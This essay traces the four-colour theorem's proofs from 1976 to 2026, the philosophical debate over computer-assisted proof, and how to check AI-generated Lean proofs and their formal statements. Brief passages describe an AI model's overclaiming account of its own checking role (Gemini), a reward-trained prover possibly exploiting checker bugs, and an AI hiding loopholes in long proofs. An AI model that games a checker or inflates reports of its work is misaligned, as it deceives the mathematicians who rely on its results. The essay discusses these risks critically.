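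In 1986 the editor of the *Mathematical Intelligencer* invited Appel and Haken to address the rumours about their proof. They replied that it was "a pity to spike a good rumor" and blamed the rumours on a misinterpretation of Schmidt's results. Their article, "The four color proof suffices", explained the error and described their methods in some detail. In 1989 the American Mathematical Society published their book *Every Planar Map is Four Colorable*, which gave the full text with the known errors corrected, added details, and printed all the microfiche pages. *Truth like water will find its way out* (Soifer, 2015) gives the book's length as 741 oversized pages.

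The book gave readers one corrected text in place of two papers and a box of film, but it was no easier to check. Some mathematicians accepted the result without enthusiasm. In a letter of August 1991, which Soifer quotes, Paul Erdős said he was willing to accept the proof, since "beggars cannot be choosers", but would be much happier with one that didn't need a computer.

In April 1986, the computer scientist John McCarthy argued in his *Letter to Mathematical Intelligencer* that making the proof more convincing required using the computer more. He wanted a single run of a program, together with a proof that if the program outputs yes, the theorem is true. A proof checker could then check that proof. Somebody did this almost twenty years later.

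### The 1997 proof

Neil Robertson, Daniel Sanders, Paul Seymour and Robin Thomas had been working together on other graph theory problems, some of which depended on the four-colour theorem. In *The Four-Colour Theorem* (1997), they wrote that Appel and Haken's proof "has not been fully accepted", and gave two reasons. Nobody could verify the computer part by hand, which they thought might be a necessary evil. They were more disturbed that the part meant to be checked by hand was extraordinarily complicated and tedious, especially as the theorem had a history of incorrect proofs.

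In 1993 Neil Robertson, Daniel Sanders, Paul Seymour and Robin Thomas started to read Appel and Haken's proof, mainly for their own peace of mind, and gave up after about a week. Checking the reducibility part alone would have meant writing a lot of software and typing in descriptions of some 1,400 graphs, and reducibility wasn't even the controversial part. They decided it would be easier and more fun to find their own proof by the same general method, which took them a year.

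Their unavoidable set has 633 configurations, less than half as many as the old one. They used 32 discharging rules, compared with 487 in the original by Wilson's count. Their paper gives the original count as "300+", which may be where some later accounts got that figure. Soifer's count of 20 rules for the new proof doesn't match the paper. They also confirmed Heesch's conjecture that a configuration can always be found no further from a vertex with positive charge than its neighbours' neighbours. A configuration can't wrap around and run into itself within such a small area, a problem that had been a major source of complications for Appel and Haken.

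The paper divides the work between reader and machine far more cleanly. To avoid fractions, the authors multiplied every charge by ten, so a vertex of degree d starts with 10 × (6 − d) units and the total is 120 instead of 12. Some vertex must therefore still have positive charge after the rules have moved it around, and they had to show that one of the 633 configurations always lies nearby. Vertices of high degree are easy. In about a page and a half, the authors prove that if no such configuration is nearby, each neighbour sends the vertex at most 5 units. It then finishes with at most

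> 10 × (6 − d) + 5d = 60 − 5d,

which is zero or less when d is 12 or more. A similar calculation shows that vertices of degree 5 and 6 finish with exactly zero. A smallest counterexample has no vertices of degree below 5, so only degrees 7 to 11 remain.

Those five cases account for most of the argument's length. Their proofs come to some 13,000 lines, many of which take thought to verify. The authors estimated that checking this part by hand would take a few months, and admitted that although any one line can be checked by hand, the whole can't "really" be checked that way. They wrote the lines in a format that a computer can check, and the check took about 20 minutes on a Sun workstation of the time. Testing the 633 configurations for reducibility took another three hours.

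Robertson, Sanders, Seymour and Thomas responded to doubts about a computer proof by having the computer do more of the work. Wilson explains that they considered computers more reliable than people for long and complicated checks. The errors found in the first proof after publication support this view, because they were in the discharging and in a drawing, both of which were done by people.

They also noticed that the reader and the computer could be checking different configurations, because the reader sees 633 drawings in the paper's appendix while the program reads 633 configurations from a file. They treated the file as the real list and the drawings as illustrations. One lemma asks the reader to look through the drawings, so they had the program check that lemma on the file as well.

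They published the programs and data, and told readers that to be sure of the result they would need to read and run the programs or write new ones. Gašper Fijavž later wrote independent programs for the proof. In 2014 the authors released *Reducibility in the Four-Color Theorem*, which gives more detail on one of the two lemmas that the paper had only said a computer had verified. A home computer could now repeat in an afternoon a check that had once taken 1,200 hours on university machines.

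Readers still had to take part of the proof on trust, mostly the software. A few people had written the programs for this one theorem, and a reader who ran them had to believe that they did what the paper said. The paper also left out some of the mathematics. The authors called one lemma, about how a configuration sits inside a larger map, a "folklore" theorem and omitted its proof as "straightforward but lengthy".

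### Gonthier's formal proof

In 2005 Georges Gonthier, then at Microsoft Research in Cambridge, announced a formal proof of the four-colour theorem in Coq, a proof assistant now called Rocq. He had begun the work with Benjamin Werner, and he described it in the *Notices of the American Mathematical Society* in 2008. He kept the 633 configurations and the general plan of the 1997 proof, and had Coq check the whole argument, including the parts that earlier authors had done by hand or left to the reader.

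Much of the effort went into proving facts that people can see in a drawing. In Kempe's argument, for example, a closed loop of red and green vertices cuts the blue neighbour off from the yellow one. A proof assistant can't check this from a picture, so Gonthier described a map by its darts, which are roughly the ends of its edges, together with rules that give the next dart around each vertex and each region. He then had to prove, for darts, that a closed loop separates its inside from its outside. He also proved the link back to ordinary maps, so the final theorem is about regions in the plane.

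The case check needed a different idea. A formal proof could in principle spell out every colour swap for every colouring of every ring as a separate logical step, but it would be hopelessly long. Gonthier instead did what McCarthy had asked for:

1. He wrote a program in Coq's own language that tests whether a configuration is reducible.
2. He proved in Coq that whenever this program answers yes, the configuration really is reducible.
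3. He had Coq run the program on each of the 633 configurations.

In Coq, running a program can be a step in a proof. When Coq ran the test on a configuration and the result was yes, the theorem from step 2 gave a proof that the configuration is reducible. If a bug had made the test wrongly return yes, that theorem would have been impossible to prove. Coq therefore checked a proof that Gonthier's program was correct, whereas someone had to read the code of the 1976 and 1997 programs to judge whether they were.

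Readers still had to trust Coq, particularly the part that accepts each step and runs the calculations. They also had to trust the compiler and the hardware, and check that the formal definitions of a map and a colouring match the ordinary ones. Only the definitions are specific to map colouring, and they are short enough to read. Toft and Jensen point out in *Problem 2.1*, a running set of notes on the theorem, that the software can check general mathematical proofs and wasn't tailored to this problem. This means people who use Coq for other work also have a chance of finding its bugs.

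### Proofs since then

Mathematicians have kept producing new proofs since 2005, although the theorem hardly needed another. John Steinberger's, which appeared in a journal in 2010, uses only D-reducible configurations. Replacing a C-reducible configuration with a smaller one can create a vertex joined to itself, which can't be coloured, so a proof that uses such configurations has to check that this hasn't happened. Steinberger avoided this check but needed more configurations and more computer time. He supplied scripts that let a computer check the discharging in a few minutes, and readers need no new programs to check the proof.

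A team of six from Japan, Denmark and Canada posted the newest proof, *The Four Color Theorem with Linearly Many Reducible Configurations* (Inoue, Kawarabayashi and colleagues, 2026), in March 2026, for presentation at the Foundations of Computer Science conference that November. They wanted a faster way to colour maps. The 1997 proof guarantees one reducible configuration somewhere in the map, so a program has to find it, remove it and start looking again. This takes time proportional to n² for a map with n countries. The new proof shows that the number of reducible configurations in every triangulation grows in proportion to its size, so a program can reduce many at once and finish in about n log n time.

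To get this, they had to search the flat parts of the map, where every vertex has degree 6 and earlier researchers had found nothing they could use. Their unavoidable set has 8,202 configurations and includes all of Steinberger's. Appel and Haken went through about 10,000 neighbourhoods by hand. The new proof has to cover more than 2¹⁰⁰, so the program sorts them into groups. The checks take a couple of hours on a computer with 256 cores, and no reader needs to look at the configurations.

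| Proof | Configurations | Who or what checked unavoidability | Software that tested reducibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appel, Haken and Koch, 1977 | 1,482 | People | Purpose-written programs |
| Robertson and colleagues, 1997 | 633 | People for the short cases, a computer for the rest | Purpose-written programs, public |
| Gonthier, 2005 | 633 | Coq | A program proved correct in Coq |
| Steinberger, 2010 | 2,822 (Wilson's table has 2,832) | Computer-checked scripts | Existing programs |
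| Inoue and colleagues, 2026 | 8,202 | C++ programs, plus a written argument | C++ programs, public |

The 2026 proof has no formal version, so in this respect it returns to the standard of 1997. Its authors explain that the calculation is so large that they need a fast language like C++, and that a formal proof would need a proof assistant with an accepted formal account of C++ and its libraries. They ask readers to check the work in stages instead. The paper describes each algorithm in prose and proves that it does what they claim. It then gives detailed pseudocode, which a reader can compare with the C++ line by line without having followed the mathematics.

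They also used Gemini, Google's AI model, to check the pseudocode and the code, but say that this is "no guarantee of correctness". They then print Gemini's suggested description of its role, which claims that its checking ensured that the software "flawlessly executes the deductive mathematics". Their own statement is the more reliable one. A bug in their programs could make the faster colouring method fail, but Gonthier's proof of the four-colour theorem would still stand.

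### What moved opinion

Accounts differ on when the doubts ended. Quanta Magazine says that most people gradually accepted the first proof and that the community accepted the 1997 one immediately. According to the survey in *Intensive use of computing resources for dominations in grids*, all doubts disappeared in 2005 with Gonthier's work. Wilson wrote in 2016 that concerns about the use of a computer "continued to rumble on" and still did. These accounts are easier to reconcile if they refer to different doubts.

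Distrust of computers as such seems to have faded mainly with time. The 1997 proof relied on a computer for more of the argument than the original had, so mathematicians should have liked it less if the computer had still been their main objection. By then, many had their own computers and could run the check themselves.

Resolving doubts about the hand-made part took further work, because the survival of a proof over time is weak evidence that it is correct. Kempe's proof had stood for 11 years with a fatal mistake in it. Schmidt's partial check found errors in the discharging, which Haken was able to repair, but the proof was still too tedious for others to finish checking. Robertson and his colleagues did more to resolve the doubts by simplifying the proof. They cut the discharging rules from hundreds to 32 and put nearly everything that remained long into a form that a machine could check.

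Independent recomputation, first by Allaire and then in each new proof, made a coincidence of errors less and less likely. The later proofs aren't completely independent, though, because they all follow Heesch's plan and use the same basic theory of reducibility. The 2026 paper also reuses some earlier results and Steinberger's list. A mistake in the shared theory could have survived every recomputation. Gonthier's formal proof is the best protection against such a mistake, because Coq checked the theory along with the cases. Most mathematicians already accepted the theorem by then, but the formal proof removed the last serious reason to suspect a bug or a gap.

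None of this has satisfied the people who wanted to know why four colours are enough. Carsten Thomassen, who co-wrote the 2026 proof, told Quanta Magazine that he would like a proof without a computer, and that he will never stop thinking about it.

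## Whether a proof no one can read gives knowledge

Cook (2026) writes in *A 50-year-old computer-assisted proof* that everyone is now satisfied that the four-colour theorem is true. Nobody, however, has followed every step of any proof of it, and philosophers have argued since 1979 about what kind of knowledge this is. Some think mathematicians know the theorem in the same way as any other. Others think the knowledge is closer to what experiments provide, and at least one has argued that Appel and Haken didn't prove the theorem at all. The AI-generated proofs of 2026 reopen the argument, because people have read even less of them.

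### Tymoczko's argument

Thomas Tymoczko started the debate with a 1979 paper in the *Journal of Philosophy*. His argument relies on the old distinction between a priori knowledge, which rests on reasoning alone, and a posteriori (or empirical) knowledge, which rests at least partly on observation or experiment. For example, people can know a priori that the sum of two even numbers is even, but they know the boiling point of water empirically. Philosophers had commonly held that people know all mathematical theorems a priori.

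Secco and Pereira (2017), in *Proofs Versus Experiments*, reconstruct the argument in roughly these steps:

1. A proof in the traditional sense is convincing, surveyable and formalisable.
2. The four-colour proof is convincing and formalisable, but it isn't surveyable, because no one could verify the computer's calculations in a lifetime.
3. Mathematicians fill this gap with confidence in the computer, which rests "on the assessment of a complex set of empirical factors". Running the program is therefore a kind of experiment.
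4. So mathematicians know the theorem only a posteriori, and anyone who accepts it as a theorem has changed the concept of proof.

Tymoczko thought that mathematicians did know the four-colour theorem, but that "our knowledge must be qualified by the uncertainty of our instruments, computer and program" (quoted in the lecture slides *Computers, mathematical proof, and the nature of the human mind*). He also concluded that mathematics has empirical content and that its theorems are not always more certain than the findings of natural science.

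The answer depends heavily on what "surveyable" means. Secco and Pereira complain that Tymoczko uses the word in different senses, for taking in a proof at a glance, checking it step by step, and doing the calculations by hand. Hardly any long proof can be taken in at a glance, so the first sense can't be what sets the four-colour proof apart. Following the philosopher Bassler, they find it more useful to distinguish local from global surveyability. A proof is locally surveyable if a person can check each step, and globally surveyable if a person can grasp why the steps are enough to prove the theorem.

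The four-colour proof fails the local test but arguably passes the global one. A reader who has worked through the Birkhoff diamond knows what the program did to each configuration, and can understand why an unavoidable set of reducible configurations proves the theorem. Tymoczko conceded that a complete printout of the reducibility calculations would be of little use to mathematicians.

Paulson (2023), in *When is a computer proof a proof?*, applies the same three criteria to proof assistants. Any proof in a proof assistant is formalisable, since it is already formal, and he thinks that getting a machine to accept a proof is usually harder than convincing a knowledgeable mathematician. Some formal proofs are also surveyable, and the languages Mizar and Isar were designed to be legible. But Gonthier's formal proof of the four-colour theorem still relies on Coq to test 633 configurations,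 a computation nobody can follow in full, so Tymoczko could repeat his third step with Coq in place of the original programs.

### Surveying as a way of checking

In 1980 Paul Teller replied that Tymoczko had confused a proof with the verification of a proof. Teller wrote that if he couldn't follow a good mathematician's complicated argument, that wouldn't make it a proof in a different sense. The same is true of a proof by a computer that uses human methods of proof. Someone who worries about a bug is worrying that the proof may be wrong, which is a familiar concern and doesn't require a new concept of proof.

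Ted Swart made a related point about proofs by exhaustion. In such a proof, the author first shows that the theorem holds if every case on a list has some property, then makes the list and tests each case. The list may be short enough to test in one's head or so long that only a computer can finish it. The logic is the same at any length, so it's hard to see how long the list would have to be for the argument to stop being a proof.

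I think these replies refute the claim that the concept of proof has changed, but they don't settle whether a proof no one can read gives knowledge. Even if the computer produced an ordinary proof, nobody has followed it, so people must have some other reason to believe it's correct, presumably that the machine reported success.

According to Secco and Pereira, the logician Dag Prawitz agrees with Tymoczko that people know the four-colour theorem only a posteriori, but he doesn't think this makes it doubtful. A computer's report of having found a proof can be more trustworthy than a person's.

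Swart disagreed, arguing, according to the Mathematical Association of America's summary, that it is reasonable to regard all mathematical truths as a priori, however people arrive at them. The disagreement may be partly about the meaning of "a priori". Reasoning alone can establish that a large number is prime, and in that sense the fact is a priori, but someone who believes it only because a computer printed "prime" hasn't done the reasoning. Swart also proposed a new category between conjecture and theorem, which suggests that he too saw some difference in how firmly mathematicians had established such results.

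### Trust in ordinary calculation

Michael Detlefsen and Mark Luker, also writing in 1980, accepted that the four-colour proof has an empirical element but denied that this was new. Anyone who relies on a calculation has to believe that it was carried out without arithmetical slips and that the result was written down correctly. Pure reasoning can't establish either belief, because both are about what happened on a particular occasion. So if relying on a computer makes the four-colour theorem empirical, the answer to a long division done on paper is empirical too.

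The theorem's history gives this reply some support. In a footnote, Secco and Pereira describe Appel's recollection of a talk that Haken's son gave at Berkeley in 1977. Listeners over 40 couldn't believe that a proof by computer was correct, and those under 40 couldn't believe that 700 pages of hand calculations were. The errors found later supported the younger group's doubts.

*Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs* (De Millo, Lipton and Perlis, 1979) gives another example. Two groups of topologists, one American and one Japanese, announced contradictory results about the same object. They exchanged proofs, and although each group had every reason to find a mistake in the other's, neither could. Then a third group produced a proof that agreed with the American result, and the Japanese group went back to reconsider. Scientists handle a disputed measurement in much the same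 way.

But the comparison with experiments can go too far, because a calculation can be fallible without being an experiment. Shelley Stillwell pointed out that someone who repeats an experiment may get a different result without anyone having made a mistake. If someone repeats a calculation and gets a different result, at least one of the two results is wrong. When the computer at Brookhaven contradicted Heesch's list in 1971, there had to be an error somewhere, because whether a configuration is reducible doesn't change.

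Stuart Shanker drew a much sharper distinction, concluding in 1987 that Appel and Haken had given an empirical solution to the four-colour problem rather than a proof of a theorem. Following Wittgenstein, he held that a proof must let people grasp the rule behind it, and he thought Appel and Haken had only described a procedure that a machine carried out.

Secco and Pereira answer that a description of a procedure can serve as the rule. People must be able to survey the instructions, but they need not survey a record of the machine following them. Appel said something similar in 1984, when he called this an "easily replicable proof" because a worried reader could write a program, type in the data and run the test again. This seems to me a good answer to Shanker, but it works only if people understand the procedure.

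### Relying on a computer as on another mind

Tyler Burge developed a different answer in 1998, starting from a distinction between justification and entitlement that Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Cognition through Understanding* describes as central to his work. A person with a justification can give reasons for a belief, but someone can be entitled to a belief without being able to give any.

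Memory is an example of what he has in mind. Halfway through a proof, a mathematician remembers proving a lemma that morning and uses it without first testing her memory. Nor does she state in her paper that her memory is reliable. Her ground for the lemma is the argument she remembers, so it's still a priori. If she later discovers that she misremembered, she loses the entitlement, but she didn't need evidence beforehand that she remembered correctly.

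Burge says the same about other people's words. Malmgren (2006) explains that, for Burge, if a speaker knows something a priori and all goes well, the listener can come to know it a priori too. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Tyler Burge (1946—)* notes that he later applied these ideas to computer-aided proof. On this view, Appel and Haken's computer carried out reasoning that they understood and could in principle have done themselves. They were entitled to accept its output unless they had reason to think it was malfunctioning.

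A thermometer is different, because someone who trusts a thermometer isn't relying on anybody's reasoning. Tests of the computer were still necessary, but in Burge's view they only established that it could do this reasoning and weren't a premise in the argument for the theorem.

A critic can object that this moves the empirical premise without removing it. Appel and Haken used tests to check that their computer worked, and wouldn't have trusted it if it hadn't. Burge's defenders can answer that the same is true of memory, and that few people would call a proof empirical because its author has a good memory. I don't think either side has a decisive argument.

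Someone deciding whether to accept a result can mostly leave open whether the ground for believing it is a priori or empirical, because that doesn't determine how strong the ground is. Shimamoto was presumably entitled, in Burge's sense, to believe Heesch's list of D-reducible configurations, but the entry he needed was wrong. On Prawitz's view, a ground can be empirical and still be very strong.

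Burge's requirement that people understand the reasoning they rely on is the more useful part of his account. He contrasts the computer with a mathematical genius whose explanations nobody can follow. If the genius has always been right, people have good inductive grounds to believe the next claim, just as they might trust a reliable weather forecaster, but they don't have the kind of grounds that Appel and Haken had.

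### Proof as a social process

De Millo and colleagues, computer scientists arguing against a movement to prove programs correct, wanted to know how mathematicians come to believe a theorem. They had little interest in whether that knowledge is a priori. A published proof wasn't enough, because it could be wrong. Kempe's stood for 11 years before its error was found. In 1945 *Time* magazine reported that Hans Rademacher had settled the Riemann hypothesis, but his argument was wrong too.

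De Millo and his co-authors argued that a proof is a message. A mathematician explains an idea to a colleague at a blackboard, drops it if nobody finds it believable, and otherwise writes it up. Referees and readers then put the proof in their own words, generalise it, connect it with other fields and use it in further proofs. If it survives, the community comes to accept the theorem as true. They wrote that "the proof by itself is nothing". Teller, by contrast, held that a correct proof is a proof whether or not anyone can follow it. The two positions are compatible, since Teller was talking about what makes an argument a proof and De Millo and his co-authors about what makes people believe one.

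They thought a long formal verification of a program could never go through this process, because nobody would want to hear about it or be able to retell it. People would believe it "blindly, as a pure act of faith, or not at all". The 17 million lines of Lean behind the Riemann hypothesis look like an extreme example.

The four-colour theorem is a counterexample to the general claim, however. Part of Gonthier's formal proof verifies a program, since he proved in Coq that his reducibility test never accepts a configuration that isn't reducible. This verification helped remove the last serious doubts about the theorem, although it is the kind of text that was supposed to convince no one. Steinberger explains that a reader needs only to check the definitions and the final statement and trust the proof checker, not read all 60,000 lines of the proof. Other people can discuss, test and reuse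 the definitions, the statement and the checker, so the social process still takes place, but it concerns the checker and the definitions more than the proof. They can also use the theorem in their own work without reading the proof.

Gonthier did have an easier task than the programmers discussed in the 1979 paper. His test had to meet a short, fixed mathematical definition, whereas the requirements for most real software are complicated and keep changing. Leslie Lamport, a computer scientist who wrote to the journal at the time, says in his note on that *Letter to the Editor* that the paper made excellent observations but drew wrong conclusions about verification.

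Lipton (2009), in *the four color theorem*, says he tends to think Appel and Haken were right about the four-colour proof, though not from first-hand knowledge. He knows Appel's son, who had helped with the programming, and he liked Haken's modest remark that the two of them had done only the last 20 per cent. "Someone like that deserves to be right", he writes. Many people probably believe theorems for reasons like these. But an author's modesty is weak evidence that a case check is correct, and a language model doesn't have a character that a colleague could get to know.

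### From a program people understand to one they don't

Duede and Davey (2024), in *Apriori Knowledge in an Era of Computational Opacity*, apply Burge's account to AI. They argue that people can know a mathematical fact a priori purely from a computer's report that it is true, if the computer's operation is "mathematically transparent" to them. This means that they could say at any point which step of which piece of reasoning the computer is carrying out. Appel and Haken, for example, could have said which configuration their program was checking and which stage of the test it had reached.

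A neural network isn't transparent in this sense. People understand how to train one, and students write simple training procedures in a first course on machine learning. But training adjusts an enormous number of numerical weights, and nobody can say in general what method the network then uses to get from a question to an answer. Nesterov (2026) points out in *Can AI truly prove anything?* that anyone can now train a network that beats a chess grandmaster, but no one can look at its matrices and explain which insight about chess it used.

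Duede and Davey imagine a network trained on examples to do the job of Appel and Haken's program. It has never been wrong on a test case, and it classifies every configuration on the list as passing. Its output would be strong inductive evidence for the four-colour theorem, like the word of the incomprehensible genius, but they say it wouldn't give anyone mathematical knowledge.

Duede and Davey get some details of the 1976 proof wrong. In the final version of their paper, they write that the program checked whether 1,834 graphs can be coloured with four colours. It actually tested reducibility, as they had correctly written in their first version. The number 1,834, which Cook also gives, doesn't match any of Wilson's counts.

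The mistake spoils one of their examples, in which the network flags a single graph and a person confirms by hand that it disproves the theorem. A configuration that fails the reducibility test does not disprove the theorem. But the argument about transparency doesn't depend on this example.

People can also gain knowledge from an opaque system by checking what it produces. Duede and Davey discuss a 2023 result about cap sets. In this case, a cap set is a collection of eight-digit strings of 0s, 1s and 2s in which no three different strings add up to a multiple of 3 in every position. Until then, the largest known cap set had 496 strings. Researchers had a language model write programs that generate cap sets, scored the results, and gave the better programs back to the model to improve. Eventually one of the programs produced a cap set with 512 strings.

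Nobody needs to know how the model came up with that program. For any two strings, exactly one third string would complete a forbidden triple, so you can check the set by confirming, for every pair, that this third string isn't in it. Duede and Davey say that a mathematician can easily do this. But 512 strings form 130,816 pairs, and checking them by hand at ten seconds each would take about nine 40-hour weeks. Unless the set has some structure that shortens the work, it makes more sense to check them with a few lines of code.

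They defend the same method for proofs that are too long to read. Nesterov quotes David Hilbert's definition of a proof as a list of statements, each of which is either an axiom or a statement B that follows from two earlier ones, A and "if A then B". He adds that, as far as he knows, no mathematician has ever submitted a paper in this form. But if an AI model can be made to write its proof in a suitably formal language, a checker can go through it step by step, regardless of where it came from.

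Duede and Davey imagine a checker so simple that people could say what it is doing at a given moment, such as confirming that inference 15,435 follows by a standard rule. Such a checker is transparent in the way that Appel and Haken's program was. If it finds no errors, they conclude, people know a priori that a correct proof exists, and therefore that the theorem is true, even if no one understands how the model found the proof or could ever read it.

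I find this argument convincing for an ideal checker, but it needs qualification in practice. Most people who rely on Lean have never read its kernel, so they take others' word that it is transparent. The conclusion also applies only to the formal statement, which may not be the theorem people wanted to prove.

Another difficulty is that the source of a proof can matter. Appel and Haken were not searching for faults in their IBM computer, but a model trained with a reward whenever a checker accepts its proof may find and exploit a bug in the checker. A bug that would almost never matter in a human-written proof could then matter a great deal. In Burge's terms, this risk is a reason for doubt that can remove the entitlement, unless someone has also checked the proof with a separately written checker.

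The argument supports AI-generated proofs much less when they exist only in prose. Most of the manuscripts that OpenAI released in October 2026 have no formal proof of their main result. Until a competent person has checked one of these, the model's record is the only evidence readers have that it is correct. OpenAI's early withdrawal of three manuscripts is weak evidence about the overall error rate, because people could hardly have read the rest by then.

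### The two cases compared

How well the precedent fits also depends on what the AI model did. *What Remains Human in Mathematics in the Age of AI* (2026) describes some cases in which the AI system searched for mathematical objects that people could then check mechanically. In another case it describes, the system did much more of the discovery, and mathematicians checked, digested and presented the result. The table compares the 1976 proof with AI-generated proofs that have a formal version, as the best-known ones from late 2026 do.

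| | Four-colour proof, 1976 | AI-generated proofs, 2026 | How alike? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who designed the argument | Appel and Haken, following Heesch's plan | Mainly an AI model, sometimes together with a mathematician | Different |
| What people could not read | The computer's run of a test that they understood | How the model found the proof and, in practice, much of the proof itself | Partly alike |
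| Why a successful check settles the question | A prose argument shows that the list of cases is complete | The checker accepts only valid steps, and people have confirmed the formal statement | Different reasons, but people can understand both |
| What outsiders could rerun | The reducibility tests, with their own programs | The formal check, if the files are public, but not the model's search without access to the model | Alike for the check |
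| Who had an interest in the result | Two academics, whose university published the journal | Companies that sell AI models, and their employees | Both had one, but the commercial interest is new |

The two proofs differ most in global surveyability. Appel and Haken couldn't follow every step, but they knew why the steps were enough. For the parts of the Riemann hypothesis proof that Claude worked out, Alpöge may not be able to say why the mathematical argument works, although he can say why a proof that Lean accepts should be valid. Lean's acceptance can be enough to know that a theorem is true, even if mathematicians don't gain the understanding that many of them want from a proof.

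The 1976 proof was also easier to repair than a proof that nobody understands. When a configuration failed, Appel and Haken knew what it was for and could choose another. If someone finds a gap in an AI-generated proof that nobody understands, they may have to ask the model for a new proof.

Appel and Haken wanted their proof to succeed, as AI companies do, although they asked for demanding referees. A company's interest in success matters less for the formal check than for its decisions about which results to announce, how to describe the model's share of the work, and when to let outsiders see the files. OpenAI, for example, had still not released its Yang–Mills paper weeks after announcing the result. If a company publishes a formal proof, anyone with a suitable computer can run the check without trusting the company, but they still have to find out whether the formal statement matches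 the one in the announcement.

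## Checking that the claimed result is the one proved

A reviewer first has to check that the formal statement matches the intended theorem, because proof-checking software can't check this. Doing this first also saves work, since the statement and its definitions often fill only a few pages when the proof runs to millions of lines, and if they are wrong, nobody needs to read the rest.

In practice the check has five parts:

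1. Write the claim as one precise sentence that includes every condition.
2. Compare it with an accepted statement of the problem, if possible one that somebody wrote before there was a proof to fit it to.
3. Read every definition that the formal statement uses, including those from shared libraries.
4. Test the definitions on cases with known answers.
5. Search the literature for an earlier solution.

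### Statements that pass the checker and say the wrong thing

Consider the smallest natural number that is not the sum of two natural numbers. No such number exists, because every n equals n + 0, and Lean counts 0 as a natural number. Lean nevertheless accepts this file, a simplified version of an example that Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen give in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (2026):

```lean
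import Mathlib

noncomputable def m : ℕ :=
  sInf {n : ℕ | ∀ x y : ℕ, x + y ≠ n}

theorem square_formula : (m + 1) ^ 2 = m ^ 2 + 2 * m + 1 := by
  ring
```

The definition makes m the least natural number that is not the sum of two natural numbers. No number has this property, so the set of such numbers is empty. `sInf` returns the least member of a set of natural numbers, but a function in Lean must return something for every input, and `sInf` returns 0 for the empty set. So m is 0 and the theorem is true, but a reader would take it to be about a number that has the property. Lean would also accept a proof that m = 0, which in words means that 0 is the smallest number that isn't a sum of two natural numbers. That is false, since 0 = 0 + 0.

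If someone defines a number as the least one with some property, they can check the definition by proving that the number has that property. The check fails here because they would have to prove that no two natural numbers add up to 0, which is false since 0 + 0 = 0.

Contradictory assumptions do more damage, because anything follows from a contradiction. A theorem that starts from a natural number smaller than 0 can end with any conclusion at all:

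```lean
theorem rh (n : ℕ) (h : n < 0) : RiemannHypothesis :=
  absurd h (Nat.not_lt_zero n)
```

A theorem is vacuously true if no object satisfies all its assumptions. Checkers can rule this out by producing at least one object that does. The problem is obvious in a theorem about natural numbers below 0, but a long list of technical conditions can hide it.

In January 2026, Lean users found faults of this kind in a public formal statement of the Navier–Stokes problem and discussed them in *Budden's claims about Navier Stokes* (Freeman, 2026), a thread on their chat forum. David Budden had promised a Lean proof and said he was using this statement. The statement was, in effect, that either smooth solutions always exist or some solution breaks down.

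One Lean statement of the Navier-Stokes problem had mistakes that made both of its halves false. The first half required the time T for which a solution lasts to equal infinity, but the writer had declared T to be a real number, and no real number is infinite. This half was therefore false regardless of how fluids behave. The second half defined a breakdown as a solution that no other solution outlasts. The region of space containing the fluid had a default value, which the writer apparently thought would fix it. A user could still change the region to the empty set, where every equation holds because there is nothing to check, and make this "solution" last longer than any other, so no solution could count as a breakdown. Mirek Olšák proved in a few lines that both halves were false and posted, as a joke, a "full end-to-end Lean solution of the Navier-Stokes problem".

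Olšák also saw that repairing these faults might not be enough. If the two halves were exact opposites, as one would expect, the statement would be true by logic alone, and proving it wouldn't establish which half holds.

Tomas Skrivan, who first spotted the faults, worried that an AI model might find such a loophole and bury it in the middle of a long, respectable-looking proof. Jason Rute thought a Millennium Prize problem would attract enough scrutiny to prevent this, and was more concerned about small theorems that nobody looks at closely. Rute's concern seems the more pressing now that OpenAI has released hundreds of manuscripts at once.

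AI models haven't reliably replaced human readers in checking the translation. In the spring of 2026 Meta announced that it had translated 26 mathematics textbooks into about 500,000 lines of Lean. It had left most of the checking for faithfulness to other AI models. Bastounis and colleagues quote several Lean users who then looked at individual books. Jack McCarthy examined one for which Meta claimed to have formalised 56 per cent of the target statements, and he couldn't find any formalised statement without a fatal error. These complaints cover only some of the 26 books, but they suggest that Meta's figures reflected how much Lean accepted more than how much had been translated faithfully.

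### Searching for an earlier solution

Even if a statement is faithful and its proof is valid, the result may not be new. In October 2025 Kevin Weil, a vice president at OpenAI, announced that GPT-5 had solved ten previously unsolved problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, and had partial results on 11 more. GPT-5 had instead found papers that already solved the problems. Thomas Bloom of the University of Manchester, who keeps a website that tracks Erdős problems, called the announcement "a dramatic misrepresentation", according to Landymore in *OpenAI Researcher Forced to Delete “Embarrassing” Tweet Claiming Huge Breakthrough*.

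Weil had relied on the word "open" on Bloom's website. Bloom explained that the word meant only that he didn't know of a paper with a solution. Weil deleted the post, and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, called the episode embarrassing.

Checking the mathematics more carefully would not have prevented this mistake, because the solutions were presumably correct and Lean would have accepted a formal version of each one. Weil needed to ask where the list of open problems came from and what the model had done. The model had searched the literature well, so a language model can help with a novelty check, provided that someone reads the papers it finds.

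A literature search can show that a theorem is already known, but finding no earlier proof doesn't establish that the theorem is new, especially if few people have worked on the problem or another field uses different words for it. Asking a specialist is usually the best way to avoid missing earlier work. The risk is small for a famous problem like Navier–Stokes, because the whole field would have heard of a solution.

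A theorem can also be new even if its proof uses a known method. In January 2026 OpenAI and the AI company Harmonic said their systems had solved an Erdős problem. TechSpot reports that some mathematicians thought the solution resembled earlier human work and questioned whether the method was new. Anyone who endorses a result as new should therefore say whether they mean the theorem or the method.

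### OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof

The Navier–Stokes equations apply Newton's second law of motion to a fluid. For an incompressible fluid of constant density they are

> ∂u/∂t + (u·∇)u = −∇p + νΔu + f  and  ∇·u = 0,

where u is the velocity at each point, p is the pressure divided by the density, ν is the viscosity, and f is any force from outside, such as stirring. Viscosity tends to smooth the motion out. Mathematicians had wanted to know for about 90 years whether a flow that starts smoothly can break down anyway, with speeds that grow without limit in a finite time.

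In *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), OpenAI describes how it got its answer. On 1 September its researchers heard rumours that somebody had solved two of the Millennium Prize problems, and they set an unreleased model to work on all the open ones. They gave groups of AI agents different versions of each problem, some requiring a proof and others a disproof. Nearly 100 agents first solved a related problem about the Euler equations, which leave out viscosity. The researchers then moved agents from the other problems to Navier–Stokes, gave them the Euler solution, and passed the most useful ideas between groups.

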